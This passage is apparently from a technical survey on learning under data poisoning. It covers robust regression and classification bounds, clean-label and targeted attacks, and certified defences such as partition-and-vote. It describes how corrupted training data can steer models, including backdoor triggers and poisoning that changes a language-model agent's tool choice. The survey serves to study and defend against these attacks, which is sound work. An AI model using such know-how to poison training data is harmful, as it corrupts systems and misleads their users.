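The last two rows describe one algorithm, which alternates between refitting the coefficients and filtering out suspicious examples. It measures errors relative to the variance in each direction, which relaxes the condition from ηκ² to ηκ. Adil and colleagues showed that it needs far fewer examples than the earlier proof required. Both proofs have to show that the clean data behave well for every direction of the coefficients, and the number of directions to check grows exponentially with d. The earlier proof bounded the chance of failure in one direction by about e^(−n/d), so it needed n of order d². For Gaussian features, Adil and colleagues improved the bound to about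 e^(−n), up to logarithmic factors and factors that depend on η, so n of order d is enough.

In the worked case, the fast method needs one twenty-fifth as many examples as the method that estimates the covariance first, but its error is almost five times as large. An error of 0.71σ is useful only if the true predictions are typically much larger than that, since always predicting zero gives an error equal to their typical size. The guarantee may not apply here, because ηκ is 0.5 and the proof requires it to be below an unstated constant.

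The fast method also saves time, because its running time of nd√κ/η comes to about 10¹⁵ operations. Computing a covariance matrix directly from 40 billion examples takes about 4 × 10¹⁸ multiplications, before any filtering.

### Could a better algorithm avoid these costs?

A learner with unlimited time needs only four million examples in the worked case, so the gap comes from requiring the algorithm to be efficient. Some evidence suggests that efficient algorithms cannot close the gap completely, but each result holds only under certain conditions.

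For statistical query algorithms, Diakonikolas and colleagues proved a lower bound for unknown covariance. To get an error below the order of √η, such an algorithm must either ask exponentially many queries or ask for an average so precise that estimating it takes on the order of d² examples. Adil and colleagues extended this to larger condition numbers. If ηκ is below a constant, an efficient algorithm of this kind cannot get an error below the order of √(ηκ) unless some query takes at least about

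d² / (√κ · e^(O(1/η)))

examples. This matches the accuracy of the fast method. However, the exponential factor makes the bound meaningful only if η is at least of order 1/log d. With η = 0.05 and a constant of 1 in the exponent, the factor is about 490 million, and the bound in the worked case is less than one example.

Another result from the same paper covers the opposite case, where ηκ is large. It concerns tests based on *low-degree polynomials* of the data, a class that includes many standard algorithms. Suppose the clean features have variance 0.01 in one unknown direction, on which the label depends, and variance 1 in every other direction, so κ is 100. An adversary with η = 0.05 plants examples with variance 19.81 in the unknown direction. The average variance in that direction is then 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 19.81 = 1, the same as in every other direction. The planted labels also cancel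 the correlation between the clean features and their labels. As a result, the first three moments of the mixture match those of data in which the features and the label are unrelated.

Adil and colleagues prove that low-degree tests need at least the smaller of dη²κ² and d²η² examples, up to logarithmic factors, to distinguish the two cases. Here, with d = 10,000, both quantities are 250,000. With fewer examples, an efficient algorithm probably cannot do much better than always predicting zero.

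The construction requires ηκ to be at least 1 − η, so it does not cover the worked case, where ηκ is 0.5. Adil and colleagues also note that researchers recently found a counterexample to the general conjecture that hardness for low-degree polynomials implies hardness for all efficient algorithms. Nobody has shown that an error of 0.15σ at η = 0.05 requires 40 billion examples. Nobody knows whether any efficient algorithm can succeed with as few as dη²κ² examples for κ up to √d.

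### What intact features save

When the features are Gaussian and the adversary sees the data, the best possible error is of order ησ whether the adversary can change only labels or whole examples. In both cases, exact recovery is possible at low corruption rates if the honest labels have no noise. The error is lower for a label-only adversary that is restricted further, for example to false labels that do not depend on the features. When the features are badly spread, the error no longer grows with R if the corrupted positions are random.

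The assumptions about the genuine data differ more between the two settings. When the corrupted positions are random, Chen and colleagues need only a bound on the length of the feature vectors. If the adversary can corrupt whole examples, no learner can protect the coefficient of a feature that appears in fewer messages than the adversary can replace. Many features of real mail are this rare, including most individual words. Keeping the features intact does not protect such a coefficient either if the adversary can choose which positions to corrupt.

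Intact features also make the computation simpler. Hard thresholding repeats least-squares fits, and the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy required. Least absolute deviations can be solved with a standard linear program. A learner facing corrupted features needs filters or robust gradients, which require enough knowledge of the clean distribution to recognise abnormal variance.

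The saving in data comes mainly from knowing the covariance matrix. If every feature vector is genuine, the learner can compute the matrix from the training set and rescale the features so that κ is about 1. An adversary cannot hide a direction with variance 0.01 by changing labels. Bhatia and colleagues' guarantee therefore doesn't depend on κ and requires a number of examples proportional to d. Under whole-example corruption, the learner has to estimate the matrix from feature vectors, some of which are false, and this raises the requirement from 4 million examples to 40 billion in the worked case. A trusted unlabelled sample would also provide the matrix.

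## What do other restrictions buy, such as correct labels or a trusted part of the data?

Under the label-only assumption, an adversary can corrupt the labels but not the features. A mail provider can arrange the opposite by having its own staff label the training messages. Outsiders then cannot plant a false label, but they can still send messages that end up in the training set. The provider could also check a small sample by hand, or record which account each report came from. Each arrangement takes work and blocks different attacks.

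### Correct labels on planted messages

*Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions* (Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty, 2026) studies a monotone adversary, which reads the n clean examples and then adds as many messages as it likes, all correctly labelled. The clean rule fits every example, planted or genuine, so ERM returns a rule that fits them all, including the n clean ones. Its error is therefore at most of order d log(n/d)/n, where d is the VC dimension, just as if the adversary had added nothing. This bound doesn't depend on the corruption rate, so it holds even if planted messages outnumber genuine ones a thousand to one.

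On clean data, some learners beat ERM and reach an error of order d/n, without the logarithm. Correct additions can harm all the known ones. The worst affected is the one-inclusion graph algorithm, which classifies a new message in three steps:

1. List every way in which the rules in the class can label the training messages and the new message together.
2. Link any two labellings that differ on exactly one message, and pick a winner for each link, so that no labelling loses more links than necessary. No labelling ever has to lose more than d.
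3. Find the labellings that match all the known labels. If there are two, they differ only on the new message, and the winner of their link gives the prediction.

The proof of its accuracy relies on *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the messages is equally probable. The new message is therefore equally likely to be any of the n + 1 messages. The correct labelling loses at most d links, and each link concerns one message, so the probability of a mistake is at most d/(n + 1).

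In a spam version of Larsen and colleagues' attack, genuine mail consists of 2,000 equally common types of message, all legitimate. Each type has a twin that never occurs in genuine mail. The class of rules has VC dimension 1. It contains the clean rule, which flags nothing, and 2,000 others, each of which flags a different type and its twin. The provider has 1,000 clean messages. For each type that appears in them, the adversary adds its twin, correctly labelled as legitimate.

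Before the attack, about 600 types appear exactly once in the training set, and each gives the correct labelling one link. The correct labelling may lose at most one of these links, so it almost never loses the one that concerns the new message. After the attack, every training message has a twin, so a rule that flags a type seen in training contradicts at least two labels and its link disappears. If the new message is of an unseen type, the link that concerns it is the only one left. Either winner of that link satisfies step 2, and an algorithm that picks at random is wrong half the time. About 61% of new mail is of an unseen type, so the error is about 30%. Larsen and colleagues prove that the error is at least 1/4 for every large n. Given the same data, ERM returns a single rule that is wrong about at most one type, so its error is at most 0.05%.

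Although the twins contain no false information, they break exchangeability, because the new message is the only one without a twin. If the adversary must choose its additions before it sees the sample, the clean messages and the new one are exchangeable again, and the bound of d/(n + 1) holds.

Other optimal learners train ERM on several large subsets of the data and take a majority vote. A constant number of planted examples can raise their error by the logarithmic factor, but no more. Nobody knows whether any learner can achieve an error of d/n against a monotone adversary. For some problems with many possible labels, nobody knows whether any learner's error even shrinks to zero against this adversary. ERM has no general guarantee for these problems, and every known general method relies on the one-inclusion graph.

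### Correct labels on replaced messages

An adversary that replaces examples removes evidence, even if the replacements are correctly labelled. *Learning under p-Tampering Attacks* (Mahloujifar, 2017) studies *p-tampering*, in which each example is open to tampering with probability p (η in the notation used here) and the adversary may replace an open example with any correctly labelled one. Learning remains possible in essentially every case where it is possible on clean data. This result no longer holds if the adversary chooses which examples to replace.

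For example, suppose 900 of 10,000 training messages are copies of one message v, two candidate rules disagree only on v, and η is 0.1. An adversary that chooses which messages to corrupt can replace all 900 copies with correctly labelled copies of other mail. The training set then contains no information about v's label, so a deterministic filter misclassifies v under one of the two rules, with an error of 0.09. If the corrupted positions are random, the adversary can remove only about 90 copies, and the filter can learn v's label from the other 810.

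If all labels are correct, ERM keeps the damage within η even when the adversary chooses which examples to corrupt. Its filter fits every surviving example, so in the original sample it can misclassify only the messages that the adversary removed. This bound is half of ERM's worst case of 2η without the restriction. Requiring the adversary to leave features intact does not lower that worst case.

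### Clean-label attacks on one known message

All these bounds concern the filter's average error across messages. But an adversary may care about a single message, such as a competitor's invoice it wants the filter to block, and may tailor the training data to that message. Shafahi and colleagues showed in 2018 that correctly labelled training images can make a neural network misclassify a chosen test image while hardly changing its overall error.

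Blum, Hanneke and colleagues formalized this in *Robust learning under clean-label attack* (2021). The attacker knows the clean rule, the training set and the target message, and can add any number of correctly labelled examples. The *attackable rate* is the probability that such an attacker would succeed on a fresh message, and it can be far higher than the error. Suppose each message has a score between 0 and 1, each rule flags one interval of scores, and all genuine mail is legitimate. A learner that flags the longest interval containing no known legitimate message is a form of ERM. With 10,000 training messages, that interval covers about 0.1% of the range, so the error is also about 0.1%. But every message outside the training set is attackable, because the attacker can plant legitimate messages in all the other gaps until the gap around the target is the longest.

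A learner that flags the shortest interval covering all the known spam is immune, since planted examples can only extend that interval towards the true one. The same idea works for every class that is closed under intersection, meaning that if two rules are in the class, so is the rule that flags what both flag. The learner flags a message only if every rule that fits the data flags it. For a class of VC dimension d, this needs

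(21d + 16 ln(3/δ))/ε

clean examples to get the attackable rate below ε with probability 1 − δ. For intervals (d = 2), an attackable rate of 1% and 95% confidence, that is about 10,800, however many examples the attacker adds. Blum and colleagues also give robust learners for every class of VC dimension 1 and for unions of a limited number of intervals.

Linear classifiers are not learnable in this sense once there are two or more features. The proof for three features is easy to picture if messages are points on a globe. A linear rule slices the globe with a plane, and the circle where the plane meets the surface may belong to either side. Suppose all the mail that the attacker didn't plant lies on one such circle and is spam. The attacker plants messages all along a second circle of the same size, which touches the first only at the target message. These planted messages lie on the legitimate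 side of the slice, so their correct label is "legitimate".

The learner now sees a spam circle and a legitimate circle that touch at the target. Either circle could be the genuine mail, with the other planted, and the target's correct label is that of the genuine circle. The two cases are symmetric, so any learner is wrong about the target half the time. A larger sample doesn't help with the target because it only adds more points to both circles, though ERM's average error on genuine mail still goes to zero.

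An empty margin around the boundary makes linear classifiers learnable again, but the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of features. Blum and colleagues' lower bound exceeds 10³³ examples for 10,000 features, a margin parameter of 1/8 and an attackable rate of 1%. A support vector machine, which places its boundary as far as possible from both classes, needs about that many examples even if the attacker adds only one example. In high dimensions, random points are all far apart, so the attacker can put a correctly labelled example of the opposite class closer to the target than any training example of the target's own class.

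Limiting the attacker to t planted examples helps much more. The learner divides its data at random into 10t + 1 blocks, trains a filter on each and takes a majority vote. The attacker can affect at most t blocks. For any class of finite VC dimension d, roughly dt/ε examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors, and some classes require nearly that many for any learner. The vote works just as well when the planted labels are false, so under this limit, requiring the attacker to use correct labels does not substantially reduce the number of examples needed in the worst case.

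### False data aimed at one known message

If t of the n examples are bad, a fraction η = t/n, the voting bound gives an attackable rate of about dη, where d is the VC dimension. In *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (2022), Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues proved that this rate is optimal up to a constant factor when the adversary knows the test message and can replace a fraction η of the examples with anything it likes. If the adversary has no particular test message to target, the error is at most 2η for a class of any VC dimension.

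The factor d appears because the adversary can use its whole allowance on whichever message comes up. Suppose η is 0.001, so the adversary controls 10 of 10,000 examples. Suppose also that 100 rare types of message each have about five copies in the training set, and that the class contains a rule for every way of labelling them. Without a target, the adversary can falsify all the evidence about only two of the rare types, but with a target it only has to relabel the five copies of that one type. The learner can then do no better than guess on any of the 100 types, which together make up 5% of the mail, so its error is about 2.5%.

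This attack changes only labels, so the label-only assumption can improve the rate by at most a constant factor when the adversary chooses the positions. If the positions were random, this particular attack would fail because the adversary would rarely get access to even one of the five copies.

For the upper bound, Hanneke and colleagues also divide the data into blocks, train a filter on each and have the filters vote. With a million examples, η at 0.0001 and d = 10, their learner trains 700 filters on about 1,430 examples each. The adversary can spoil 100 of them, or one in seven. The others each have an error of at most about 0.7%, and the vote is guaranteed an error of at most 42ηd, or 4.2%. Larger blocks would give more accurate filters but fewer of them, so the adversary could spoil a larger share. Collecting more data therefore does not lower the bound.

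At η = 0.01 the same formula gives 420%, which guarantees nothing. The proven lower bound at that rate is about 0.3%, so the theory leaves the practical question open at such rates. Hanneke and colleagues did not try to find the best constants.

Targeting does more harm if no rule in the class fits the clean labels. Suppose all messages look alike and half of them are spam, so any fixed answer is wrong half the time. A deterministic learner answers "spam" once the number of spam labels passes some threshold, say 5,000 out of 10,000. In a random sample that number is usually within 150 of 5,000, so an adversary who controls 1.5% of the labels can almost always make the learner misclassify the target, which brings its error close to 1. In general, Hanneke and colleagues show that an adversary can force a deterministic learner to about twice the error of the best rule.

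Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) proved in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* that randomised learners avoid this. In the example, the learner can raise its probability of answering "spam" gradually from 0 to 1 as the share of spam labels rises from 45% to 55%. An adversary with η = 0.01 then shifts that probability by only about 0.1. Inside this range the two answers are almost equally good, so the extra error is of order 0.1, or √η.

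No learner can do much better. A learner that performs well on clean data must go from almost always answering "legitimate" to almost always answering "spam" over roughly the same range. That range contains only about ten steps of size η, so at least one step must change the probability of answering "spam" by about 0.1, and the adversary can attack at that step.

For a class of VC dimension d, the best achievable extra error is of order √(dη), up to logarithmic factors. With d = 10 and η = 0.0001, that is about 0.03, compared with 0.001 for dη. The learner that achieves it picks a rule at random, and a rule's probability falls exponentially with the number of mistakes it makes on the training data. Chornomaz and colleagues took the idea from differential privacy, which also requires that a few changed examples barely affect the output. They also show how to build a learner with the same guarantee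 when the adversary sees its random choices in advance. The distribution of mail is fixed before those choices, so the adversary cannot match it to the point where a small change switches the learner's output.

### Answering only when the answer is safe

A learner that may decline to answer can have stronger guarantees for the answers it does give. A certificate for a single prediction shows that corruption up to some size could not have changed the answer, but not that the answer is right. For example, a filter that lets every message through has a perfect certificate for each one, because no corruption can change its answer.

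In *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022) guarantee correctness instead. Their learner gives each message a label and a corruption level. The label is correct as long as the clean rule belongs to the class and the adversary has corrupted no more of the data than that level, even if it aimed every corrupted example at this message. The learner runs ERM twice, once with the message forced to be spam and once with it forced to be legitimate, and compares how many training labels each resulting rule contradicts.

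Suppose the best rule that flags a message contradicts 40 of 10,000 labels, and the best rule that lets it through contradicts 260. If the adversary controls at most 259 examples, the clean rule contradicts at most 259 labels, so it must flag the message. The learner answers "spam" with a level of 2.59%. A provider that expects at most 1% corruption can rely on this answer. If the second count were 90, the level would be 0.89%, and the provider should treat the message as undecided.

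An adversary can still make the learner withhold an answer. Balcan and colleagues show that the learner can guarantee an answer at level η for the messages on which all rules within distance 2η of the clean rule agree, and that no learner with the same guarantee can cover more. The limit follows from the two-rule argument with an adversary that changes only labels, on half of the disputed examples, so keeping the features intact does not enlarge the set of safe answers.

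How large that set is depends on the class and the features. For linear classifiers with nine features spread uniformly over a ball, 1% corruption and a sampling error of 0.1%, the learner can vouch for at least

1 − π√9 × 0.021,

or about 80% of messages. With 100 features the formula guarantees only 34%, and with 300 it guarantees nothing. The two ERM runs may also be infeasible for linear classifiers. Balcan and colleagues give a polynomial-time version for log-concave features and malicious noise, which can leave a fraction of order η√d of messages undecided, up to logarithmic factors.

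The provider also has to handle the undecided mail, for example by passing it to a person. The guarantee fails if the clean rule lies outside the class, because an adversary can then produce a confident wrong answer. In Balcan and colleagues' extension to imperfect classes, this can happen only on messages that every low-error rule in the class also gets wrong.

### A small trusted set when most data are bad

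None of these methods can produce one reliable rule when most of the data may be bad. If 80% of the examples are planted, the adversary can build four false data sets, each as large and as consistent as the genuine one, and each supporting a different rule. In *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2017), Moses Charikar, Jacob Steinhardt and Gregory Valiant proposed a weaker guarantee called *list-decodable learning*, in which the learner returns a short list of answers and guarantees only that at least one is accurate. In the example above, the list needs at least five entries.

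A list is possible only if the clean data have some structure. To estimate an average, Charikar and colleagues assume that the clean data have a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction. If a fraction α of the data is clean, their list has about 1/α entries, and one of them is within about σ/√α of the truth, ignoring logarithmic factors. At α = 0.2, that distance is about 2.2σ. The same approach works for many problems in which the learner minimises a convex loss, if the gradients of the clean examples do not vary too much in any direction.

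The provider can then use a small set of trusted labelled messages to choose a filter from the list, by counting each filter's mistakes on them and keeping the one with the fewest. By a standard bound, about 1,060 trusted messages are enough to measure the error rates of five filters to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, and about 1,520 are enough for 50 filters. These numbers don't depend on how many features the filters use, so the provider can do the most demanding part of the learning with untrusted data and use the trusted data only to choose between the resulting filters.

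The trusted messages need labels, because an unlabelled sample would not help against an adversary that copies genuine messages and changes only their labels. All five data sets would then have the same features. The provider must draw the messages at random from accounts it knows to be genuine and pay careful people to label them. Most organisations can afford a thousand labels, but a set of that size contains only about one example of any type that makes up 0.1% of the mail. It therefore helps keep the average error low but gives little protection to a rare type that an adversary targets.

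### Data in batches

A provider that knows which account sent each report can instead assume that corruption is restricted to hostile accounts. These accounts may send anything, but every report from an honest account is genuine. The corruption rate η is then the fraction of accounts that are hostile.

Suppose the provider wants to know what share of reported messages are newsletters, and the true share is 30%. If the reports arrive in one pool and 10% are false, the estimate can be off by up to about 10 percentage points, however many reports there are. Suppose instead that the reports are grouped by account, with 100 from each. The newsletter share among an honest account's reports has a standard deviation of about 4.6 points, so an account that reports only newsletters stands out. To blend in, a hostile account must stay within about 10 points of the true share, so if 10% of accounts are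 hostile, they can move the average by only about 1 point.

Mingda Qiao and Gregory Valiant proved in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (2018) that the best possible error for learning a distribution over a finite set of outcomes from batches of k examples is of order η/√k. The error therefore shrinks as each honest source contributes more examples.

Classification benefits in the same way. Suppose 100 accounts each supply enough mail to train a separate filter. Ten accounts are hostile, and the filters trained on the other 90 each have an error of 1%. A majority vote can misclassify a message only if at least 40 of those 90 filters do, which can happen on at most 90 × 1%/40 = 2.25% of the mail. This holds even if the adversary knows the target message, since the hostile accounts cannot affect the other 90 filters. As the batches grow, the error goes to zero. Nikola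 Konstantinov and colleagues proved a general result of this kind in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (2020). An adversary who controlled the same share of the examples but could spread them across all 100 accounts could spoil every filter.

The guarantee depends on counting accounts correctly. The shop's rival who opened a few hundred accounts would control a few hundred batches, so the provider has to make accounts hard to create, for instance by verifying identities. The guarantee also requires honest accounts to resemble one another. A florist and a bank receive different mail, and a learner that discards unusual batches may discard the florist's. If honest batches come from slightly different distributions, the difference adds error that larger batches don't remove.

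## How much larger are certificates for neural networks when only labels can change?

The regression and classification guarantees described so far assume a clean rule from a known class, clean features with a known spread, or both. Nobody can check these assumptions for a deep neural network trained on photographs. A certificate does not need them, because it proves only that no corruption of the training data up to a given size could have changed one prediction of one trained model. In paired experiments from 2020, assuming the features were clean raised the number of false labels a typical prediction could provably withstand by a factor of 1.3 on one set of images and about 44 on another.

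### Splitting the data and counting votes

The simplest certificates come from Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*. Their method has three steps:

1. Compute a number from each training example with a fixed formula, called a hash, and use it to assign the example to one of k parts. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values and take the remainder after division by k.
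2. Train a separate network on each part.
3. Classify a new image by letting every network vote, and return the class with the most votes.

The hash depends only on the example, so adding or deleting an example changes only one part, and at most one network can change its vote. The learners in the previous section that train filters on separate blocks rely on the same fact, but their bounds hold for the worst case, whereas a certificate uses the actual votes on one image.

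Suppose k is 100, there are two classes, and the networks vote 70 to 30. Each changed vote moves from the winner to the loser, so 20 changes produce a tie. Levine and Feizi break ties in favour of the class with the lower number. The certificate is therefore 20 if the winner is class 0, and 19 if it is class 1, which would lose the tie. In general, the certificate is half the winner's lead over its closest rival, rounded down, where any rival that would win a tie is counted as having one extra vote.

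A certificate of 20 covers any mixture of 20 insertions and deletions. Replacing an example is a deletion followed by an insertion, and the two may affect different parts, so the same certificate covers only 10 replacements. It covers 20 label flips, however, because changing a label doesn't change the pixel sum. The image stays in its part, so each flip counts the same as one insertion.

The proof also requires that training on the same part always produces the same network. So Levine and Feizi sort the examples in each part before training and fix the random seed, since otherwise a network's vote might change for reasons unrelated to its data.

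A certificate computed this way cannot exceed k/2, so splitting the data into more parts raises the limit but gives each network less to learn from. On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, networks trained on 1,000 images each are right 56% of the time, and networks trained on 50 images each are right only 23% of the time.

### Letting every network learn from all the images

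If the adversary can change only labels, all the classifiers can safely share the images. Levine and Feizi's semi-supervised version therefore divides only the labels. It first trains one network on all the images, without labels, to extract useful features. For handwritten digits, the network learns these features by predicting how far an image has been rotated. The method then trains a small classifier for each part, using the shared features and that part's labels. With 50 labels each, the classifiers for CIFAR-10 are right 76% of the time, compared with 23% when the images are divided too.

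The table compares the two versions on CIFAR-10, MNIST (60,000 handwritten digits) and GTSRB (39,209 German traffic signs in 43 classes). The median certificate is the amount of corruption at which half the test images are still correctly classified and certified. It is measured in insertions and deletions for whole-example corruption, and in label flips for label-only corruption.

| Data | Parts k | Whole examples: clean accuracy | Whole examples: median certificate | Labels only: clean accuracy | Labels only: median certificate |
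|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 | 95.6% | 485 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 | 93.9% | 645 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 | 90.9% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 | 90.3% | 124 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.5% | None | 89.0% | 392 |
| GTSRB | 50 | 89.2% | 20 | 97.1% | 25 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 55.9% | 4 | 96.8% | 50 |
| GTSRB | 400 | Not reported | Not reported | 95.8% | 176 |

Using the best row for each method, the label-only certificate is 1.3 times as large as the whole-example certificate on MNIST, 9 times on GTSRB and 44 times on CIFAR-10. Both methods are compared against label flips, since a whole-example certificate also covers the same number of them. Against an adversary that replaces images, the whole-example certificates halve to 254, 10 and 4.

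The gain is larger when the images are harder to learn. A network can recognise digits fairly well from 50 labelled examples, so seeing the other images adds little. The photographs in CIFAR-10 are harder, and if the adversary can corrupt whole examples, using more parts makes the certificate smaller. At k = 1,000 parts, the vote is right on fewer than half the test images, so there is no median certificate. If the images are trusted, going from 50 parts to 1,000 lowers accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points.

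*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) offers a theoretical reason for this pattern. It conjectures that if the best learner needs n clean examples to classify a given image, no defence trained on N examples can tolerate more than about N/n corrupted ones. If the conjecture is true, partition-and-vote with that learner is within a constant factor of the best possible defence. Trusted images help by lowering n. With N = 50,000, a learner that needs 1,000 labels can tolerate on the order of 50 corrupted examples, and one that needs 50 labels on the order of 1,000.

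Levine and Feizi applied an extreme version of this approach to telling the digit 1 from the digit 7. They sorted the 13,007 training images into two clusters without looking at the labels, then divided the labels so that each part held only one. The labels are used only to name the clusters. The resulting classifier is 95.5% accurate, and its predictions withstand 5,952 false labels, or 45.8% of the total, which is close to the one half at which no method can work.

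The experiments do not completely isolate the effect of the label-only assumption. On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, the two versions also use different kinds of network. The shared features could also be obtained without the assumption. A provider with a separate, trusted collection of images could learn the features from it and run the whole-example method on top of them. The proof would still hold because the adversary could not change those features, though a replaced example would still count twice. As in classification, a trusted unlabelled sample might therefore provide much of the assumption's benefit.

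Training time is moderate if the classifiers are small. The 1,000 classifiers for CIFAR-10 take about 5.5 hours to train on one graphics processor, plus the time to learn the features once. The 50 networks of the best whole-example version take about 75 minutes. Both methods require a vote from every model for each prediction.

### Later versions of the vote

Certificates for whole-example corruption have improved since 2020, though they remain small on hard images. *Run-Off Election* (2023) presents a stronger form of Deep Partition Aggregation that certifies 51% of CIFAR-10 test images against 18 corruptions, twice the original median of 9. That is less than a twentieth of the 392 label flips.

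*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends the vote to networks of connected items, such as accounts that write to one another, where the adversary may falsify both labels and connections. The method assigns each connection to a part according to the features of the two items it joins. Each label or connection then belongs to exactly one part, so one change affects one vote. This works because the adversary cannot alter the items' features.

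A language model chooses among thousands of possible next words, so the vote is often close and the ordinary certificate is small. But a user may care only about preventing one particular output. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) computes the least corruption that could produce a specific harmful word or phrase. Suppose 100 models vote on an action for a software agent. 40 vote to read a file, 35 to search, 2 to delete the file, and the other 23 each vote for something different. Changing three votes can be enough to turn reading into searching, so the ordinary certificate is 2. To make deletion win outright, an adversary must change 25 votes, so the certificate against deletion is 24. The paper reports certificates of this kind for an agent's choice of tools with 0.5% of the data corrupted.

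### Smoothing over random label flips

Before partition-and-vote, the best label-flip certificates came from deliberately adding noise to the training labels. In *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020) imagine retraining a classifier many times, flipping each training label with a small probability q each time. The final prediction is the one most of these classifiers make.

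An adversary that changes a few labels barely alters the distribution of these noisy label sets, because the random flips could have produced the same changes. Let p be the share of the vote that the winning class receives. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that the prediction cannot change if the number of false labels r satisfies

r ≤ ln(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) ln(q/(1 − q))).

The formula certifies a useful number of flips only when the vote is extremely one-sided. With q = 0.1 and p = 0.99, it gives 0.92, which does not cover one flip. To certify 100 flips at the same noise level, the losing class must receive less than one vote in 10¹⁵³. More noise loosens this requirement but also makes the individual classifiers worse.

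No amount of retraining could establish such a share, so Rosenfeld and colleagues calculate a bound on it. They use a linear classifier fitted by least squares, whose prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights that depend only on the features. Since the adversary cannot change the features, the learner can compute the weights once and then bound the chance that random flips push the sum across the decision threshold. The final procedure uses no random sampling, and its certificates are certain rather than probable.

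The method certifies half of CIFAR-10 test images against 175 label flips, compared with 392 for the semi-supervised vote. In telling the digit 1 from 7, it reduces clean accuracy from 99.1% to 94.5%. Its value is clearest on a set of 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish, where Rosenfeld and colleagues could change more than 99% of an ordinary network's predictions with at most 23 false labels each. For 81.3% of the test images, their own classifier's prediction was correct and certified against 23 false labels.

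The formula measures the difference between noisy label sets with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, one of a family called f-divergences. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) uses f-divergences to certify robustness against backdoor attacks, in which corrupted training data makes a network respond to a hidden trigger.

### Counting the flips exactly

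Partition-and-vote treats each network as if one false label could change its vote. A network trained on thousands of labels is usually much more stable. To measure its stability, the learner has to analyze the network's internals and find the smallest number of false labels that would change a given prediction.

Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, prove that this problem is NP-complete for linear classifiers even when the features are intact. They compute upper and lower bounds instead.

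*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) derives an exact certificate for neural networks by studying networks with extremely wide layers. As the layers grow wider, training such a network becomes equivalent to a simpler method that classifies a new image by a weighted vote of the training labels. The weights depend on how similar the images are, as measured by the neural tangent kernel. A false label can also change the weights of the other labels, which makes certification difficult. The paper expresses all the possibilities as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Solving it is practical only for a few hundred labels. In the paper's experiments, robustness levelled off over a middle range of corruption as the adversary was allowed to change more labels.

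Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, made the calculation fast enough for full image sets. They limit how strongly training responds to any single example. Below a certain limit, the weights no longer depend on the labels, so the adversary's best attack is to flip the most influential labels first. Suppose seven labels contribute 4, 3, 2, 2, 1, −1 and −1 to a prediction, for a total of 10. Flipping the first label lowers the total by 8, to 2. Flipping the second as well lowers it to −4 and changes the prediction, so the exact certificate is one flip.

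The same information also raises the certificate for the vote. In the earlier example of 70 votes to 30, suppose a tie favours the winner and each of the 70 networks needs at least five label flips to change its vote. The adversary must change 21 votes, which takes at least 105 flips, so the certificate rises from 20 flips to 104. When networks need different numbers of flips, Mohgaonkar and colleagues find the combination that needs the fewest by solving a version of the knapsack problem, which takes time proportional to k² for each class.

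With this method, using fewer parts can give larger certificates. On CIFAR-10, one of their models has a median certificate of 219 flips with 10 parts and 173 with 1,000. On MNIST, the figures are 356 with 12 parts and 82 with 1,200. This happens when the individual models are strongly regularised, which keeps them from following single labels closely. With weak regularisation, the certificates grow with the number of parts, as they did for Levine and Feizi.

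Mohgaonkar and colleagues' median of 219 on CIFAR-10 is lower than the older median of 392, even though they count only correctly classified images, which is an easier standard. The two results use the same image features but different classifiers. However, a single wide network trained on all the labels keeps some CIFAR-10 predictions certified up to about 1,000 flips, or 2% of the training labels. Levine and Feizi's vote among 1,000 parts cannot certify any prediction beyond 500 flips, because they assume that one flip is enough to change a network's vote.

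The certificates are exact only for networks of infinite width. With high probability, the output of a real network whose narrowest layer has width w differs from that of the infinite-width network by an amount of order (ln w)/√w. At a width of 10,000 this is about 0.09, leaving out the constant, so a close decision may have no valid certificate. For CIFAR-10, the certified network has no nonlinear step of its own, so it is a linear classifier on features learned earlier. Certification takes between five seconds and two minutes per image, depending on the number of parts.

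Corrupted features are harder to handle in this framework, because an adversary who edits a training image can change its similarity to the image being classified. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) covers such changes for graph neural networks, again with a mixed-integer program. Mohgaonkar and colleagues still describe efficient certificates against corrupted features as an open challenge.

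### Following every possible training run

The methods above either train many models or study an idealised one. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, certify one ordinary network by keeping track of every network that corrupted data could have produced. For each weight, they maintain a lowest and a highest possible value. At every training step they do the following:

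1. Bound each example's gradient (the direction in which it pulls the weights) over all weights currently possible and all changes the adversary may make.
2. Assume that the adversary corrupts the n examples in the batch that can do the most damage.
3. Widen the range of each weight accordingly.

After training, they check whether any combination of weights within the ranges would change the prediction. If none would, the prediction is certified.

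The method handles corrupted labels, corrupted features or both. A linear classifier shows why corrupted labels are easier to handle. Its gradient for one example is (p − y)x, where p is the predicted probability of class 1 and y is 0 or 1. Flipping the label changes the gradient by exactly the size of x, which the learner can compute. If the adversary can choose x freely, the gradient can be arbitrarily large, so the learner must clip large gradients during training before it can certify anything.

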